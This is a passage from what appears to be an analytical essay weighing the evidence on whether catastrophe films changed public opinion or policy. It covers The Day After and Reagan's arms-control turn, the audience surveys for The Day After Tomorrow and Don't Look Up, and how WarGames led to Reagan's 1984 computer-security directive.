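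The teams also asked about different things. They tended to find changes when they measured salience, fear or beliefs about the horrors of nuclear war, but almost none when they measured policy support, which is the most consistent result in the set. Part of the reason is that the freeze was already popular. Overpeck reports that by 1982 polls put support for it as high as eight in ten. David Craig, a former television producer who believes that the film helped to end the Cold War, concedes in GBH's *Forty Years After The Day After* (2023) that it shifted public opinion only nominally, since most people already favoured disarmament.

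Nelson and Slem had a better explanation. Their students' attitudes to arms control were linked to other beliefs, such as whether the Soviet Union wanted arms control, whether nuclear superiority mattered and how probable a war was. *The Day After* dealt with hardly any of these, so it gave supporters and opponents of a freeze more reason to fear war but little reason to change their minds about how to prevent it. A viewer could come away convinced that nuclear war would be far worse than she had imagined, and still believe that Moscow would cheat on a freeze and that only a strong arsenal would deter an attack. Eight in ten Americans may have supported a freeze, but about as many doubted that the Soviets would honour one.

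Overpeck describes two families who appeared on a television news programme. Before the film, they had demonstrated on opposite sides of the nuclear weapons debate. The Levys called the film propaganda to make Americans disarm, and the Bartons called it a slap in the face for the complacent. The families agreed on the film's message and disagreed only about whether it was a good one.

Conservatives had feared that *The Day After* would sway the public and hoped that *Amerika* would, but neither expectation had much foundation. ABC showed *Amerika*, a long miniseries about life in a United States under Soviet control, in 1987, and Adams polled people before and after it. According to EPPC (1987), the Ethics and Public Policy Center in Washington, 45 percent had thought that the country spent too much on its military, and 42 percent of those who watched still thought so afterwards. The share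 who said that spending was too low stayed at 15 percent.

Evidence about how long the film's effects lasted is thin. Overpeck recounts that six months after the broadcast, some high school students in New York and Chicago described its effect on them. One, who was about to vote for the first time, thought the film had helped make nuclear weapons a major factor in the decision. Another said his friends had talked about it for a few days and then got bored. According to survey data that Powell assembled in a master's thesis, the expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was already falling when the film aired.

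### Reagan at Camp David

In the popular account, the film mattered because Reagan saw it, was horrified, and turned from confrontation with the Soviet Union to arms control, which led to the 1987 treaty that abolished the two countries' land-based medium-range missiles. The four checks for claims about officials suit this case unusually well because Reagan kept a diary.

Reagan certainly saw the film. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October, which his foundation has published online, he wrote that he had run the tape that morning at Camp David, the presidential retreat, nearly six weeks before the public saw it. Some secondary accounts instead put the viewing on 5 November, two weeks before the broadcast. Hopkins evidently did not know that Reagan had already seen it, since his memo of 3 November urged Meese and the president to watch it "if you have not already done so". Reagan's *Diary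 Entry* (1983) for 20 November, the day of the broadcast, records that he watched Errol Flynn in *Robin Hood* and does not mention *The Day After*.

Reagan also wrote about the film in his diary on the day he saw it. Nearly every retelling quotes his remark that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed", but fewer include the rest of the entry. He could not say whether the film would help the "anti nukes", and his own response was that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to see that there was never a nuclear war. Deterrence was already his policy, and he wrote nothing about changing his mind, contrary to some popular accounts.

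His later remarks were cooler. Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for 18 November described the film as "anti-nuke" propaganda. Two days after the broadcast he said publicly that it was well handled but told people nothing they did not already know. The film had moved him, and he took it as an argument for what he was already doing. The first two checks are met, but his recorded reaction is evidence against a conversion.

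### The case that the film helped to turn him

The case rests mainly on timing. According to the Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan*, the political scientist Beth Fischer argues that the administration reversed its Soviet policy within about ten weeks. On 31 October 1983, a senior State Department official gave a speech denouncing Soviet conduct around the world. On 16 January 1984, Reagan gave a conciliatory address on relations with Moscow. Fischer attributes the president's change of mind to three events around that time, according to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*: *The Day After*, a briefing on nuclear war plans, and a NATO exercise that alarmed the Soviets.

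Craig (2023) makes a similar case in *The Day After*. He regards Reagan as a nuclear abolitionist whose staff kept this quiet, and thinks that the events of that autumn, including the film, brought his policy into line with his convictions. The most interesting evidence comes from a briefing on 18 November, the Friday before the broadcast, when the defence secretary and the country's top general took Reagan through the complete plan for responding to a nuclear attack. In his diary he called it "a most sobering experience". Craig quotes him as adding that the sequence of events in several ways paralleled the ABC film, but this isn't in the diary entry for that day, so it is probably a later recollection and therefore weaker evidence. If Reagan did think so, the film had helped him picture what the plan described, much as *The China Syndrome* may have helped Americans picture the accident at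 Three Mile Island when they watched the news. This is more believable than the claim that a television film changed his policy.

### Rival causes

Against this stand a great many other reasons for Reagan to act as he did, several of them older than the film.

Reagan hated nuclear weapons long before 1983. According to the Heritage Foundation's *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, he called for their abolition in 1945 and intended to help lead a rally against them in Hollywood that December. In February 1982, he received his first full briefing on the plans for fighting a nuclear war. The National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, reproduces the briefing's outline in *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*. The outline included an estimate that a massive Soviet attack could kill 80 million Americans without civil defence. The archive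 says nobody knows what Reagan thought of the briefing. In mid-1983, the defence secretary and the top general took part in a war game that ended, by one account, with half a billion dead in the first exchanges, though nobody knows whether Reagan heard about it.

The softer policy towards Moscow had also begun earlier. George Shultz, the secretary of state, was promoting a four-part agenda for talks with the Soviets, covering arms control, human rights, regional conflicts and relations between the two countries. The State Department's official collection of documents, *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume IV, Soviet Union*, dates this agenda to between January and April 1983, more than five months before Reagan saw the film. *Cold War Termination* makes the same objection to Fischer, that Reagan was already showing some flexibility in the spring. On 1 September a Soviet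 fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and the anger that followed could have interrupted an opening already under way. In that case the ten-week reversal was partly a return to the policy of that summer.

In early November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet forces raised the readiness of some aircraft in response, and Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain, reported that Moscow feared a real attack. In Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021), Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, recalls that "it did bother him" that the Soviets could believe this. The National Security Archive (2013) quotes another interview in which McFarlane remembered discussing the Soviet reaction with Reagan several times during a trip to Asia that ended on 14 November. Both are recollections from long afterwards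 and deserve the same caution as a film-maker's.

Historians still argue about how dangerous the episode was. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles used archives from the former Soviet bloc to argue that the Soviet leaders never took the exercise for a disguised attack or considered striking first. He allows that some people in the West may have come to believe otherwise. Only Reagan's own beliefs bear on what influenced him, and his diary gives a good idea of them. On 18 November he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that somebody ought to tell them no one in Washington intended it. The following June he wondered whether they were "scared of us".

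Reagan's diary entry is the best evidence for judging between the causes. Its new thought is about Soviet fear, whereas *The Day After* shows the effects of a nuclear attack on Kansas. A report that Moscow expected an American attack could have given Reagan the idea, as could the shooting down of the airliner, which the Soviets had apparently mistaken for a spy plane. The film would hardly have done so. The dates also count against the war plan briefing as the origin of the opening to Moscow, since Reagan and Shultz discussed a private channel to the Soviets on 16 November, two days before the briefing.

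### What Reagan did next

The third check is whether a later decision fits the hazard in the story, and the decisions closest to the film fit badly. Above all, the freeze campaigners wanted to keep the new Pershing II missiles out of West Germany. Overpeck notes that ABC had even cut a reference to the missiles from the script. The deployment went ahead after Reagan had seen the film. By Fischer's own dating, the administration's hard line also continued for at least three weeks after Reagan saw it.

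The speech of 16 January 1984 fits better, but Reagan gave his own reason for it. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the speech reproduces his diary entry from that evening, which says he and his staff had crafted it to "counter Soviet propaganda" that the United States was not sincere about peace, and to hold a door open. The entry does not mention the film. The two countries resumed talks on nuclear arms more than a year later. The treaty on medium-range missiles came at the end of 1987, four years after the broadcast and more than two years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in Moscow and Reagan had a Soviet leader he could negotiate with.

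If any decision followed from Reagan's recorded reaction, it was to speed up the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan to shoot down missiles in flight, a decision the activists would have hated. According to Overpeck, Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the film depressed him and that he ordered faster work on the plan once he realised that some officers on both sides thought a nuclear war winnable. But he had announced the plan in March 1983, so at most the film strengthened a commitment he had already made in public.

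Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable impact on Reagan's foreign policy, and that seems right. The film probably added to Reagan's existing dread of nuclear war, as the hacking thriller *WarGames* may have done a few months earlier. The claim that it caused his turn to arms control fails the third check for the 1983 decisions, and the rival causes explain at least as much about those from 1984 on.

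### Officials answer back

Officials did spend time on *The Day After*, mostly working out how to answer it. Hopkins proposed in a memo that Reagan address the nation for five minutes immediately before the film, so that he would reach nearly everyone about to watch without drawing in more viewers, as a speech earlier in the week might. In the draft address, Reagan agreed that nuclear war was horrifying but argued that everything in the film could still happen under a nuclear freeze, because thousands of warheads would remain.

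Hopkins also drafted a newspaper article that advised supporters of a strong defence not to mock the dialogue, attack ABC for showing the film, complain about its politics, deny that nuclear war was possible or quibble over how bad it would be. They should accept the horror and turn the argument to how to prevent it. He rewrote the plot so that Reagan declared a nuclear freeze, the Soviets grew bolder, and the same war followed. His reasoning matches what Nelson and Slem later found in their students. Viewers who are horrified by nuclear war still have to decide which policy makes it less likely, so an official can accept everything the film shows without changing his policy.

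*The Apocalypse Will Be Televised* (Underwood, 2011), a dissertation that draws on the Reagan Library's files, describes a plan for officials to repeat that mutual deterrence was the best way to prevent a war, put senior figures on television to reassure the public, and be ready to paint critics as soft on communism. Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 November that Shultz was going on ABC right after the film and that "we're going to take it over" as a demonstration of why his policies must continue. When the film ended, Shultz appeared from his living room. Gizmodo's *Reagan Thought This 1983 Nuclear Apocalypse Movie Validated His Nuclear Policy* quotes him as calling the film a vivid portrayal of the fact that "nuclear war is simply not acceptable", a principle he said had been the basis of American policy for decades.

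The small shift towards Reagan may be due to Secretary of State Shultz's rebuttal as much as to the film. Adams's team carried out its "after" interviews that same evening, when some respondents had presumably just heard him, and the survey can't separate the two effects. The administration had feared that the broadcast would reduce its support, but the only measurable change that night was in its favour.

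Officials still respond to films like this. Kathryn Bigelow's 2025 Netflix thriller *A House of Dynamite* shows the American government in the minutes after someone launches a single nuclear missile at Chicago. Interceptors fired from Alaska fail to stop it, and a character puts their chance of success at 61 percent. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Missile Defense Agency, the part of the Pentagon that builds the interceptors, had disputed this portrayal in an internal memo, saying that its interceptors had hit their targets in every test for more than a decade. That record rests on only a handful of tests, which the agency planned itself. Hopkins had warned in 1983 that people who had just watched a city burn would see this kind of reply as "mere quibbling".

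## Two climate films, The Day After Tomorrow and Don't Look Up

*The Day After* (1983) was hard to study because Americans had been arguing about it for weeks before some researchers interviewed anyone. Roland Emmerich's climate film *The Day After Tomorrow* was easier to study because teams in Germany, Britain and the United States had questionnaires ready when it opened in about 80 countries at the end of May 2004. Teams in Germany and in Norwich, England, surveyed people as they entered the cinema and again as they left. The film and *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 satire about a comet, are among the best-measured examples of catastrophe fiction.

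In *The Day After Tomorrow*, government climate scientist Jack Hall warns that melting polar ice could shut down the ocean current that carries warmth to the North Atlantic. The American vice president dismisses his warning, citing uncertainty and cost. Within weeks tornadoes wreck Los Angeles, a wave floods Manhattan and a new ice age covers the northern hemisphere. *Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004) compared the film's claims with the science of the time. It rated the melting of the ice caps as true, the shutdown of the current as contested but possible, the new ice age as very improbable or false, and the sudden temperature drops of 150 degrees Fahrenheit as false.

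Many climate scientists feared that *The Day After Tomorrow* would make the public dismiss climate change altogether, while environmental activists and Al Gore hoped it would alert people to the danger.

### Germany: a less certain audience

Reusswig's team surveyed filmgoers in six cinemas, from Berlin to Munich, between 9 June and 6 July 2004. People who had just bought a ticket filled in one questionnaire before the film and another straight after it, and received a cinema voucher in return. The team could match both questionnaires for 1,118 people.

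The researchers expected the film to make climate change seem more probable, but the share of the audience who called a change in the global climate "very probable" fell from 41.8 percent before the film to 25.7 percent afterwards. Most of those who changed their answer moved a single step, to "rather probable", and the share who thought climate change improbable rose only from 9 to 11 percent.

Random changes in people's answers can't explain the drop, because they would roughly cancel out. Of the 461 people who first answered "very probable", 247 switched to another answer, while only 69 people switched to "very probable". A wish to please the researchers can't explain it either. They had introduced the questionnaire as a climate survey by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, so anyone trying to please them would have become more certain.

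When asked for the film's main message, 82.1 percent of the same audience chose "Save the climate in order to avoid a climate disaster!" and 9.6 percent chose the answer that nothing could be done. This is limited evidence of persuasion, because viewers were choosing between two ready-made messages and a blank line, and a person can recognise a message without accepting it. Still, few of them took the film to mean that nothing could be done, although its characters learn of the danger too late to stop it and hardly mention how anyone could have prevented it.

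Some answers about action moved in the direction Emmerich wanted. The share who thought humanity could still hold back climate change, wholly or partly, rose from 45 to 55 percent, and the share who rejected waiting for better science before acting rose from 75 to 80 percent. The film did not change answers to the question closest to policy support. About 80 percent wanted Germany to strengthen its climate policy both before and after, though such high initial support left little room for an increase.

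About four weeks later the team telephoned those who had left a number, and 101 people completed all three surveys. Before the film, 48 of them had called climate change very probable. Immediately afterward 30 did, and four weeks later 33. Most of the drop remained, which is surprising because the effects of climate short stories were too small to detect after a month.

There is reason to be cautious about the telephone results, though. The people who agreed to a call were somewhat more convinced than the rest of the audience to begin with (48 percent against 42). Their views on cost also shifted. The share who thought that protecting the climate was "not all that expensive" fell from 41 percent before the film to 29 percent after it, then rose to 52 percent in the telephone interview. If the film's effect had only faded, the share would have moved back towards 41 percent but not past it.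 Something else changed their answers, perhaps the news or the switch from ticking a box to talking to an interviewer, and it may have affected their answers on probability too.

A control group would have shown how far answers drifted among people who had not seen the film. Reusswig and colleagues acknowledged this and said they had lacked the time and money for one. The missing control group matters much less for the answers they collected straight after the film. People spent the roughly two hours between the two questionnaires watching it, and little else could have changed their minds except the questions themselves.

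### Norwich: more worried, less convinced

Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, ran a similar study in Norwich soon after the film opened and got complete answers from 301 people. They hid the study's purpose more carefully than the German researchers had. They said they came from the University of East Anglia without mentioning its climate research centre, and they asked about climate change alongside AIDS, terrorism and poverty.

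The difference may show in the reasons people gave for coming. In Norwich, 74 percent said they came because they liked the trailer, and only 5 percent because they were interested in climate or environmental films. In Germany, 36 percent chose interest in the climate, the most common reason. Connect4Climate (2024), a climate communication programme, says that people went to see a blockbuster and had little interest in its climate message. That fits the Norwich answers well. The German figure may be higher because the audience there was more interested in the climate, or because people who have just agreed to a climate institute's survey about climate like to seem interested.

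Mean concern about climate change among the Norwich audience rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. Their expectation that they would experience climate change in their lifetime fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale, where eight meant absolutely certain. Both changes are small, about 0.2 standard deviations for concern and a little over 0.1 for the expectation, as experiments on other stories would suggest. About 61 percent of the audience gave the same answer on concern before and after, 26 percent gave a higher one and 12 percent a lower one.

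The next table sets the main answers from the two audiences side by side.

| Question | Audience | Before the film | After the film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change is "very probable" | Germany | 41.8% | 25.7% |
| Will experience climate change in own lifetime (1 to 8) | Norwich | 5.55 | 5.32 |
| Concern about climate change (1 to 5) | Norwich | 4.20 | 4.39 |
| Climate change is "extremely dangerous" for humanity | Germany | 56.1% | 56.5% |
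| Climate change is "extremely dangerous" for Germany | Germany | 22.4% | 32.4% |
| Humanity can still hold it back, wholly or partly | Germany | 44.7% | 55.1% |

Reusswig and colleagues report how dangerous people thought climate change was, which is close to concern without being the same thing, and the answer depended on who was in danger. The danger to humanity seemed no greater after the film, while the danger to Germany clearly did. (One paragraph of their study states the reverse, but the numbers beside it show a rise.)

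Norwich viewers also became more concerned about the loss of species and about radioactive waste, which have nothing to do with the film's plot. Their concern about poverty, AIDS, genetically modified food and terrorism did not change detectably. Lowe and colleagues think people may see environmental problems as connected, so that becoming worried about one makes them worry about the others. Or the film may have left people gloomy about what humans do to the planet. One viewer later recalled thinking about "how careless mankind is in general". Either way, part of the extra concern had little to do with anything people had learned about the climate.

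A month later the team invited participants to discuss the film, and eleven came. Most of them thought its events impossible or very unlikely, and one asked how anybody could freeze the world in a day. Several said the film had made them want to do something, and one now recycled more, but the feeling had mostly worn off. One said "the feelings fade" as day-to-day life took over. Another thought the film had affected them no more than any film does, and had spent a month after the horror film *28 Days Later* wondering how to survive a plague of zombies.

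Eleven people who came to a discussion at a university can't represent a cinema audience. Their alarm faded, whereas the German viewers still seemed less certain about climate change after four weeks. If both findings are right, viewers' doubt outlasted their worry, which is a bad result for the film-makers. This remains a guess, because neither team measured both worry and doubt in the same people a month later.

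### Why worry and doubt rose together

If people judge likelihood by how easily an example comes to mind, a vivid picture of a disaster should make that disaster seem more likely. The German result appears to contradict this theory. But the question set no time limit and did not specify what kind of change it meant, and Reusswig and colleagues think the film unsettled people's idea of what climate change was.

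Before seeing the film, most German viewers pictured climate change as slow warming, with melting ice and rising seas, that mainly affected other people. The film showed them a sudden freeze in rich countries. The team suggests a viewer might reason that if this is climate change, she is less sure it will happen. They call this explanation speculative, but it is plausible. Suppose she thinks gradual warming is 90% likely and that New York will never freeze in a week. Before the film, she takes "climate change" to mean gradual warming and rates it "very probable". Afterward, the term brings both scenarios to mind, so she rates it "rather probable", although her view of each scenario hasn't changed.

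Other answers support this explanation. When the Germans chose the most dangerous consequences of climate change from a list, the share who included cold spells rose by about 20 points and the share who included rising seas by 11. They chose heat, drought and the loss of species, which the film doesn't mention, less often than before. So vivid images may well have worked as the theory predicts, but only for the events on the screen, and climate scientists did not expect the most memorable of those events.

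Reusswig and colleagues reject a simpler explanation, that viewers dismissed the film as nonsense and climate change along with it. Only 10 percent called the film pure fiction, while 79 percent said that it exaggerated but had a reliable scientific basis. But their figures make the simpler explanation more plausible than they allow. Of the few viewers who thought the film showed just what science had found, 43 percent called climate change very probable afterwards, about the same as the whole audience beforehand. Only 24 percent of those who thought it exaggerated said the same, and 17 percent of those who thought it pure fiction. Since the team asked how realistic the film was only afterwards, sceptics may have been more likely to call it fiction. But a viewer can believe that a film has a scientific core and still become less sure about climate change because of the rest of the film.

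One man in the Norwich discussions similarly complained that he had not known "where the truth ended and Hollywood started", and thought the film would have had a stronger impact if he had known. Another participant said they would have taken the same story more seriously if it had come from the BBC.

Films probably affect concern in a different way. A scene that viewers know is impossible can still frighten them, as zombies do, and the fright may influence how they answer a question about worry a few minutes later, even if they haven't estimated how likely the event is.

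A second British study found a similar split by another method. According to Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004), a blog summary of a letter in the journal Science, Andrew Balmford and colleagues at Cambridge questioned some filmgoers before the film and others after it. Those who had seen it were more willing to spend part of an imaginary $1,000 on cutting greenhouse gases, but less likely to understand the science correctly. Because each group was questioned only once, the result can't come from people remembering earlier answers. Differences between the groups may partly explain it, though, and people may spend imaginary money more freely than their own.

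Viewers who wanted to act often did not know how. In Norwich, 44 percent said they would do more than they already did, but less than 3 percent said they would join an environmental group or lobby the government. *The Day After Tomorrow* showed a danger and a villain, the vice president, but did not suggest what viewers could do, and some people in the discussions complained about this. Those who had done something had mostly recycled, which does little for the climate. Howell (2011), in *Lights, camera... action?*, a study of the climate film *The Age of Stupid*, argues that a sense of agency, the belief that one can do something and that it is worth doing, is among the most important influences on whether people act for the environment.

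### The United States: viewers against non-viewers

The American results look far more favourable to the film. Anthony Leiserowitz, who later directed Yale University's programme on climate change communication, saw the trailers in 2004 and got funding for three national surveys. The project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, includes a prediction that the film would measurably change how likely and how severe Americans thought the effects of climate change would be, and replace their picture of gradual warming with one of abrupt catastrophe.

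For *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow*, Leiserowitz (2004) ran one survey a week before the film's release and a second four weeks later. Most Americans had not seen the film, so the second survey included extra people who had, which let him compare viewers with non-viewers.

Leiserowitz's later account for the film industry, *The Day After Tomorrow*, reports that 83 percent of the film's viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72 percent of non-viewers. More than 80 percent of viewers expected it to bring more intense weather over the next 50 years, compared with 72 percent of non-viewers. Viewers were also more likely to think that global warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or cause an ice age. They supported climate policy more strongly and were more willing to say they would change their own behaviour. Their voting intentions also differed, which Leiserowitz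 attributes to the film's apparently unflattering portrayal of the George W. Bush administration.

He concludes that a film can have "social impact at scale". The differences remained after he controlled for demographic and political factors, so the audience's age or party can't easily explain them. But these controls may not account for what people already thought about the climate. Of two Democrats of the same age and education, the one who worries more about global warming has more reason to buy a ticket. Some audiences were plainly unusual. Svoboda (2024), in *The Enduring Influence Of "The Day After Tomorrow," 20 Years Later*, recalls that several premieres drew environmental activists and voter registration tables.

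Comparing filmgoers with the general public only after they have seen a film can be misleading, because they may have been more convinced to begin with. Reusswig and colleagues cite a representative survey in which 85 percent of Germans were totally or rather convinced that the predicted climate change would happen. Of the German filmgoers, 91 percent called climate change very or rather probable before the film and 89 percent did so afterwards. A researcher who had questioned them only afterwards would have found them four points more convinced than the public and might have credited the film, although their figure had fallen by two points. The four-point gap is only approximate because the two surveys were worded differently.

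The 11-point gap in concern therefore probably reflects both a difference that was already there and an effect of the film, since people in Norwich became more concerned over a single evening. The American viewers' stronger belief that climate change is real conflicts with the German result, which is better evidence about cause because the study compared the same people before and after the film. Both results could still be correct, because Germans had a settled view of climate change that the film disturbed, while Americans' views may have been less settled.

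The gap between viewers and non-viewers in beliefs about the Gulf Stream and the ice age is harder to explain by who chose to watch. Few people would have held such specific beliefs beforehand, let alone chosen a film because of them, and the German respondents' beliefs shifted the same way between questionnaires. Viewers very likely did learn something from the film, though part of it was wrong.

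A high level of concern also doesn't mean very much. Leiserowitz's surveys distinguished concern from worry, and he found that many Americans who were concerned about global warming did not actively worry about it. He thinks this helps explain why many people express concern about the issue but give it low priority. It is easy to tell a pollster that you are "concerned", and an 11-point gap in such answers may make little difference to how people vote.

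Leiserowitz estimated that about 10 percent of Americans saw the film. If the film caused the whole 11-point gap, it raised concern nationally by just over one point, and if it caused half the gap, by about half a point. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people, with a margin of error of about three points either way, could not have detected either change. Leiserowitz acknowledges that a single film may not be enough to change the opinion of the entire public, and hopes that other films will continue the work. He planned the third survey, four months after the release, to look for lasting effects, but his later account reports no result from it.

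Television, newspapers and conversation could in principle have carried the film's message to the other 90 percent. The best sign that they did comes from a study of website traffic, which Leiserowitz describes in the same account. He and Philip Solomon Hart collected traffic figures from April to June 2004 for six sites with information about global warming, run by groups such as the Union of Concerned Scientists. Visits rose from 10 days before the release until 19 days after it. Hardly anyone had seen the film in the first 10 days, so people must have been responding to the publicity, as they seem to have done with *The Day After*. The film and its publicity drew more attention to global warming for about a month, at least among people inclined to look it up. Two of the organisations opened their special websites only when the film came out, so they missed the first week of extra interest.

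### Don't Look Up and its most absorbed viewers

In *Don't Look Up*, released on Netflix in December 2021, two astronomers discover that a comet will destroy the Earth in about six months but cannot get anyone in power to take it seriously. The president thinks about elections, the television hosts make jokes, and a technology billionaire wants to mine the comet. The director, Adam McKay, meant the comet to stand for climate change, which nobody in the film mentions.

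An article in The Conversation, written while Don't Look Up was at the top of Netflix's chart, argued that the film was drawing attention to climate change whether people loved it or hated it. This claim about salience is plausible because reviews and interviews explained that the comet stood for climate change. A viewer who missed them might have thought of the pandemic instead.

Merry and Payne's *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up* is the fullest study of beliefs and policy support. It used a nationally representative survey of 2,045 Americans, conducted in April and May 2022, in which a little under a quarter said they had seen the film. The survey measured transportation, or absorption in the story, by asking those viewers whether they could picture the events and themselves in the scene, and how mentally involved they had been.

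Viewers who were deeply absorbed in the film were more concerned about the climate, more motivated to act and more supportive of government action than people who had not seen it. Among both Democrats and Republicans, the more absorbed viewers were, the stronger their pro-environmental attitudes. Merry and Payne conclude that an absorbing film can shape public opinion on policy.

The finding agrees with the experiments in which absorbed readers' beliefs moved further towards the story's, but on its own it can't show that the film changed anyone's beliefs, because the survey questioned each person only once. Absorption also varied with politics. Strong Democrats averaged about 4.1 out of 5, while Republicans averaged around 3.5. People who already believed that politicians were ignoring a catastrophe presumably found it easier to become absorbed in a story about that.

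The moderately absorbed viewers were less motivated to act than people who had not seen the film, and less inclined to think that their own actions could help. If the film persuaded people in proportion to their absorption, these viewers should have fallen between the deeply absorbed and the non-viewers. Merry and Payne suggest that there may be a threshold of absorption below which viewers keep enough distance from the film to argue with its message. That would explain why the film failed to persuade these viewers, but it's less clear why it should have left them below the non-viewers. A simpler explanation is that the measure sorted viewers by what they already thought. Those who liked the message would have said that the film gripped them, and those who were lukewarm about it would have said that it didn't, even if the film changed neither group.

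Relying on viewers' memories adds to the problem, because nearly half of them had watched the film soon after its release and were recalling in April or May how involved they had felt around the New Year. Someone who had become more worried about the climate in between, for whatever reason, might well remember having been more gripped than they were.

### Fifteen points among Republicans

Marshall and Lu (2022) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?*, published that January in the newsletter of Potential Energy, an American organisation that runs climate advertising. They reported on a national survey with more than 2,700 responses. By their account, Democrats who watched the film became 1 percent more supportive of immediate government action on the climate and independents 9 percent more supportive, while Republicans became 15 percent less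 supportive.

If so, *Don't Look Up* turned part of its audience against its message. This is easy to believe, because the film's foolish president holds rallies where her supporters refuse to look at the sky, and a Republican might reasonably feel mocked.

But the newsletter does not describe the method. The word "became" implies that Marshall and Lu followed people over time or assigned some of them to watch the film, and they mention neither. If they did what pollsters usually do, they compared Republicans who said they had seen the film with Republicans who said they had not, and the difference could have arisen without any Republican changing their mind.

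Imagine 1,000 Republicans, 300 of whom follow politics closely. Only 60 of these 300 support immediate action on the climate, compared with 350 of the other 700. Suppose that the film is in the political news, so half of the 300 watch it out of curiosity or irritation, but only a tenth of the others do, and that it changes no one's opinion. Then 65 of the 220 viewers (30 percent) support action, compared with 345 of the 780 non-viewers (44 percent), a gap of about 15 points. The example assumes that Republicans who follow politics closely were more likely than the rest to watch the film and to oppose climate action. Both assumptions are at least as plausible as a large change of opinion caused by one satire.

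The poll's results also depend on what people were willing to admit. A Republican who enjoyed the film might keep quiet about it, while one who hated it would gladly mention it. And a Republican who was shaken by the film might call himself an independent a few weeks later, which would lower support among Republicans and raise it among independents.

Chance alone is a less likely explanation for the gap among Republicans. If the sample included 900 Republicans and a fifth of them had watched, the difference between viewers and non-viewers would have a margin of error of about eight points. The 15-point gap among Republicans is well outside that margin, the 9-point gap among independents is at its edge, and the 1-point gap among Democrats is too small to distinguish from chance. Most Democrats presumably supported climate action already.

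The two surveys' seemingly conflicting results for Republicans come from different comparisons. Merry and Payne found that Republican viewers who were more absorbed in the film held greener views than those who were less absorbed. Marshall and Lu apparently compared all Republican viewers with Republicans who had not watched. Both results would follow if most Republican viewers watched the film to dislike it, and a few were persuaded by it or already agreed with it.

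A researcher could test whether the film changes Republicans' minds by paying a random half of a group of them to watch it. Even questionnaires before and after the film, the method Reusswig's team used outside six German cinemas, would have shown whether viewers changed their minds that evening.

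## WarGames, The Cobra Event and two American presidents

A film that shifts its audience's opinions by a few points can still change policy if the president sees it. In two popular stories, a president comes across a thriller, asks his advisers whether its plot could happen, hears that it could, and orders the government to prepare. One is about Ronald Reagan and the film *WarGames*, the other about Bill Clinton and the novel *The Cobra Event*. Both are better supported than the claim that *The Day After* turned Reagan towards arms control, because each president asked officials a question and a decision on the same subject followed.

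### Reagan's question

In *WarGames*, a teenager looking for new computer games dials into the main computer of NORAD, the command that watches for an air or missile attack on North America, and nearly starts a nuclear war. The film opened on 3 June 1983, and Reagan watched it at Camp David the next evening. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan*, the screenwriter Lawrence Lasker, whose parents had often hosted the Reagans for dinner, recalls arranging the screening through Nancy Reagan's office.

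According to *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war by the journalist Kaplan, Reagan met his senior officials and sixteen members of Congress on Wednesday 8 June to discuss arms talks and a new missile. He put down his index cards, asked whether anyone had seen the film (nobody had) and recounted the plot, while some of the legislators suppressed smiles. Then he asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey returned a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Kaplan writes that the question set off a string of memos, studies and working groups. These led fifteen months later, on 17 September 1984, to National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), the first presidential directive on computer security.

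It is therefore well documented that Reagan saw the film and reacted within days. Kaplan's newspaper article on the episode, *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016), draws on papers in the Reagan Library and interviews with participants, though the exact words probably depend partly on memory. What troubled Reagan most is less certain. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with him, told MEL Magazine that it reinforced Reagan's existing wish to rid the world of nuclear weapons. Weinberg denies that any film changed Reagan's policy towards the Soviet Union.

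The directive covers only the part of the film's plot about breaking into government computers. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) states that new technology had made government systems easy to penetrate, that foreign nations were already exploiting them extensively, and that terrorists and criminals could do so too. It put the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, in charge of protecting them. It does not mention teenagers, accidental war or the film, although officials would be unlikely to cite a film in a directive even if the film had prompted it.

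### Where the directive came from

The people who answered Reagan's question already believed that outsiders could break into military computers. Willis Ware had warned in a 1967 paper that anyone with certain skills could break into a shared network. Ware was a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. The chief scientist of ARPANET, the Pentagon network from which the internet grew, found the paper annoying and asked his superior not to burden the project with security. The *WarGames* screenwriters later asked Ware whether their hero could reach NORAD by telephone, and he told them that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left a line open. Ware's warning thus reached Reagan through the film, sixteen years after the paper.

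Vessey could answer within a week because he passed the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who dealt with the NSA and had once worked there. Kaplan (2016) names Latham as the directive's main author. The film prompted Reagan to ask a question he had apparently never asked before, and specialists who had waited years for someone to ask it supplied the answer.

There was also an older policy to revise, PD-24, a directive on protecting telecommunications that President Carter had signed in November 1977. The CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), an early draft of NSDD-145, comes with a routing slip dated 7 September 1983. On the slip, a CIA official reported that Ken de Graffenreid, a member of the National Security Council staff, had convened a small group to rewrite PD-24. The group first met on 29 August, just under twelve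 weeks after Reagan's question, and worked from a draft by the NSA. These dates are compatible with Kaplan's account, but the official mentioned neither the film nor a request from the president.

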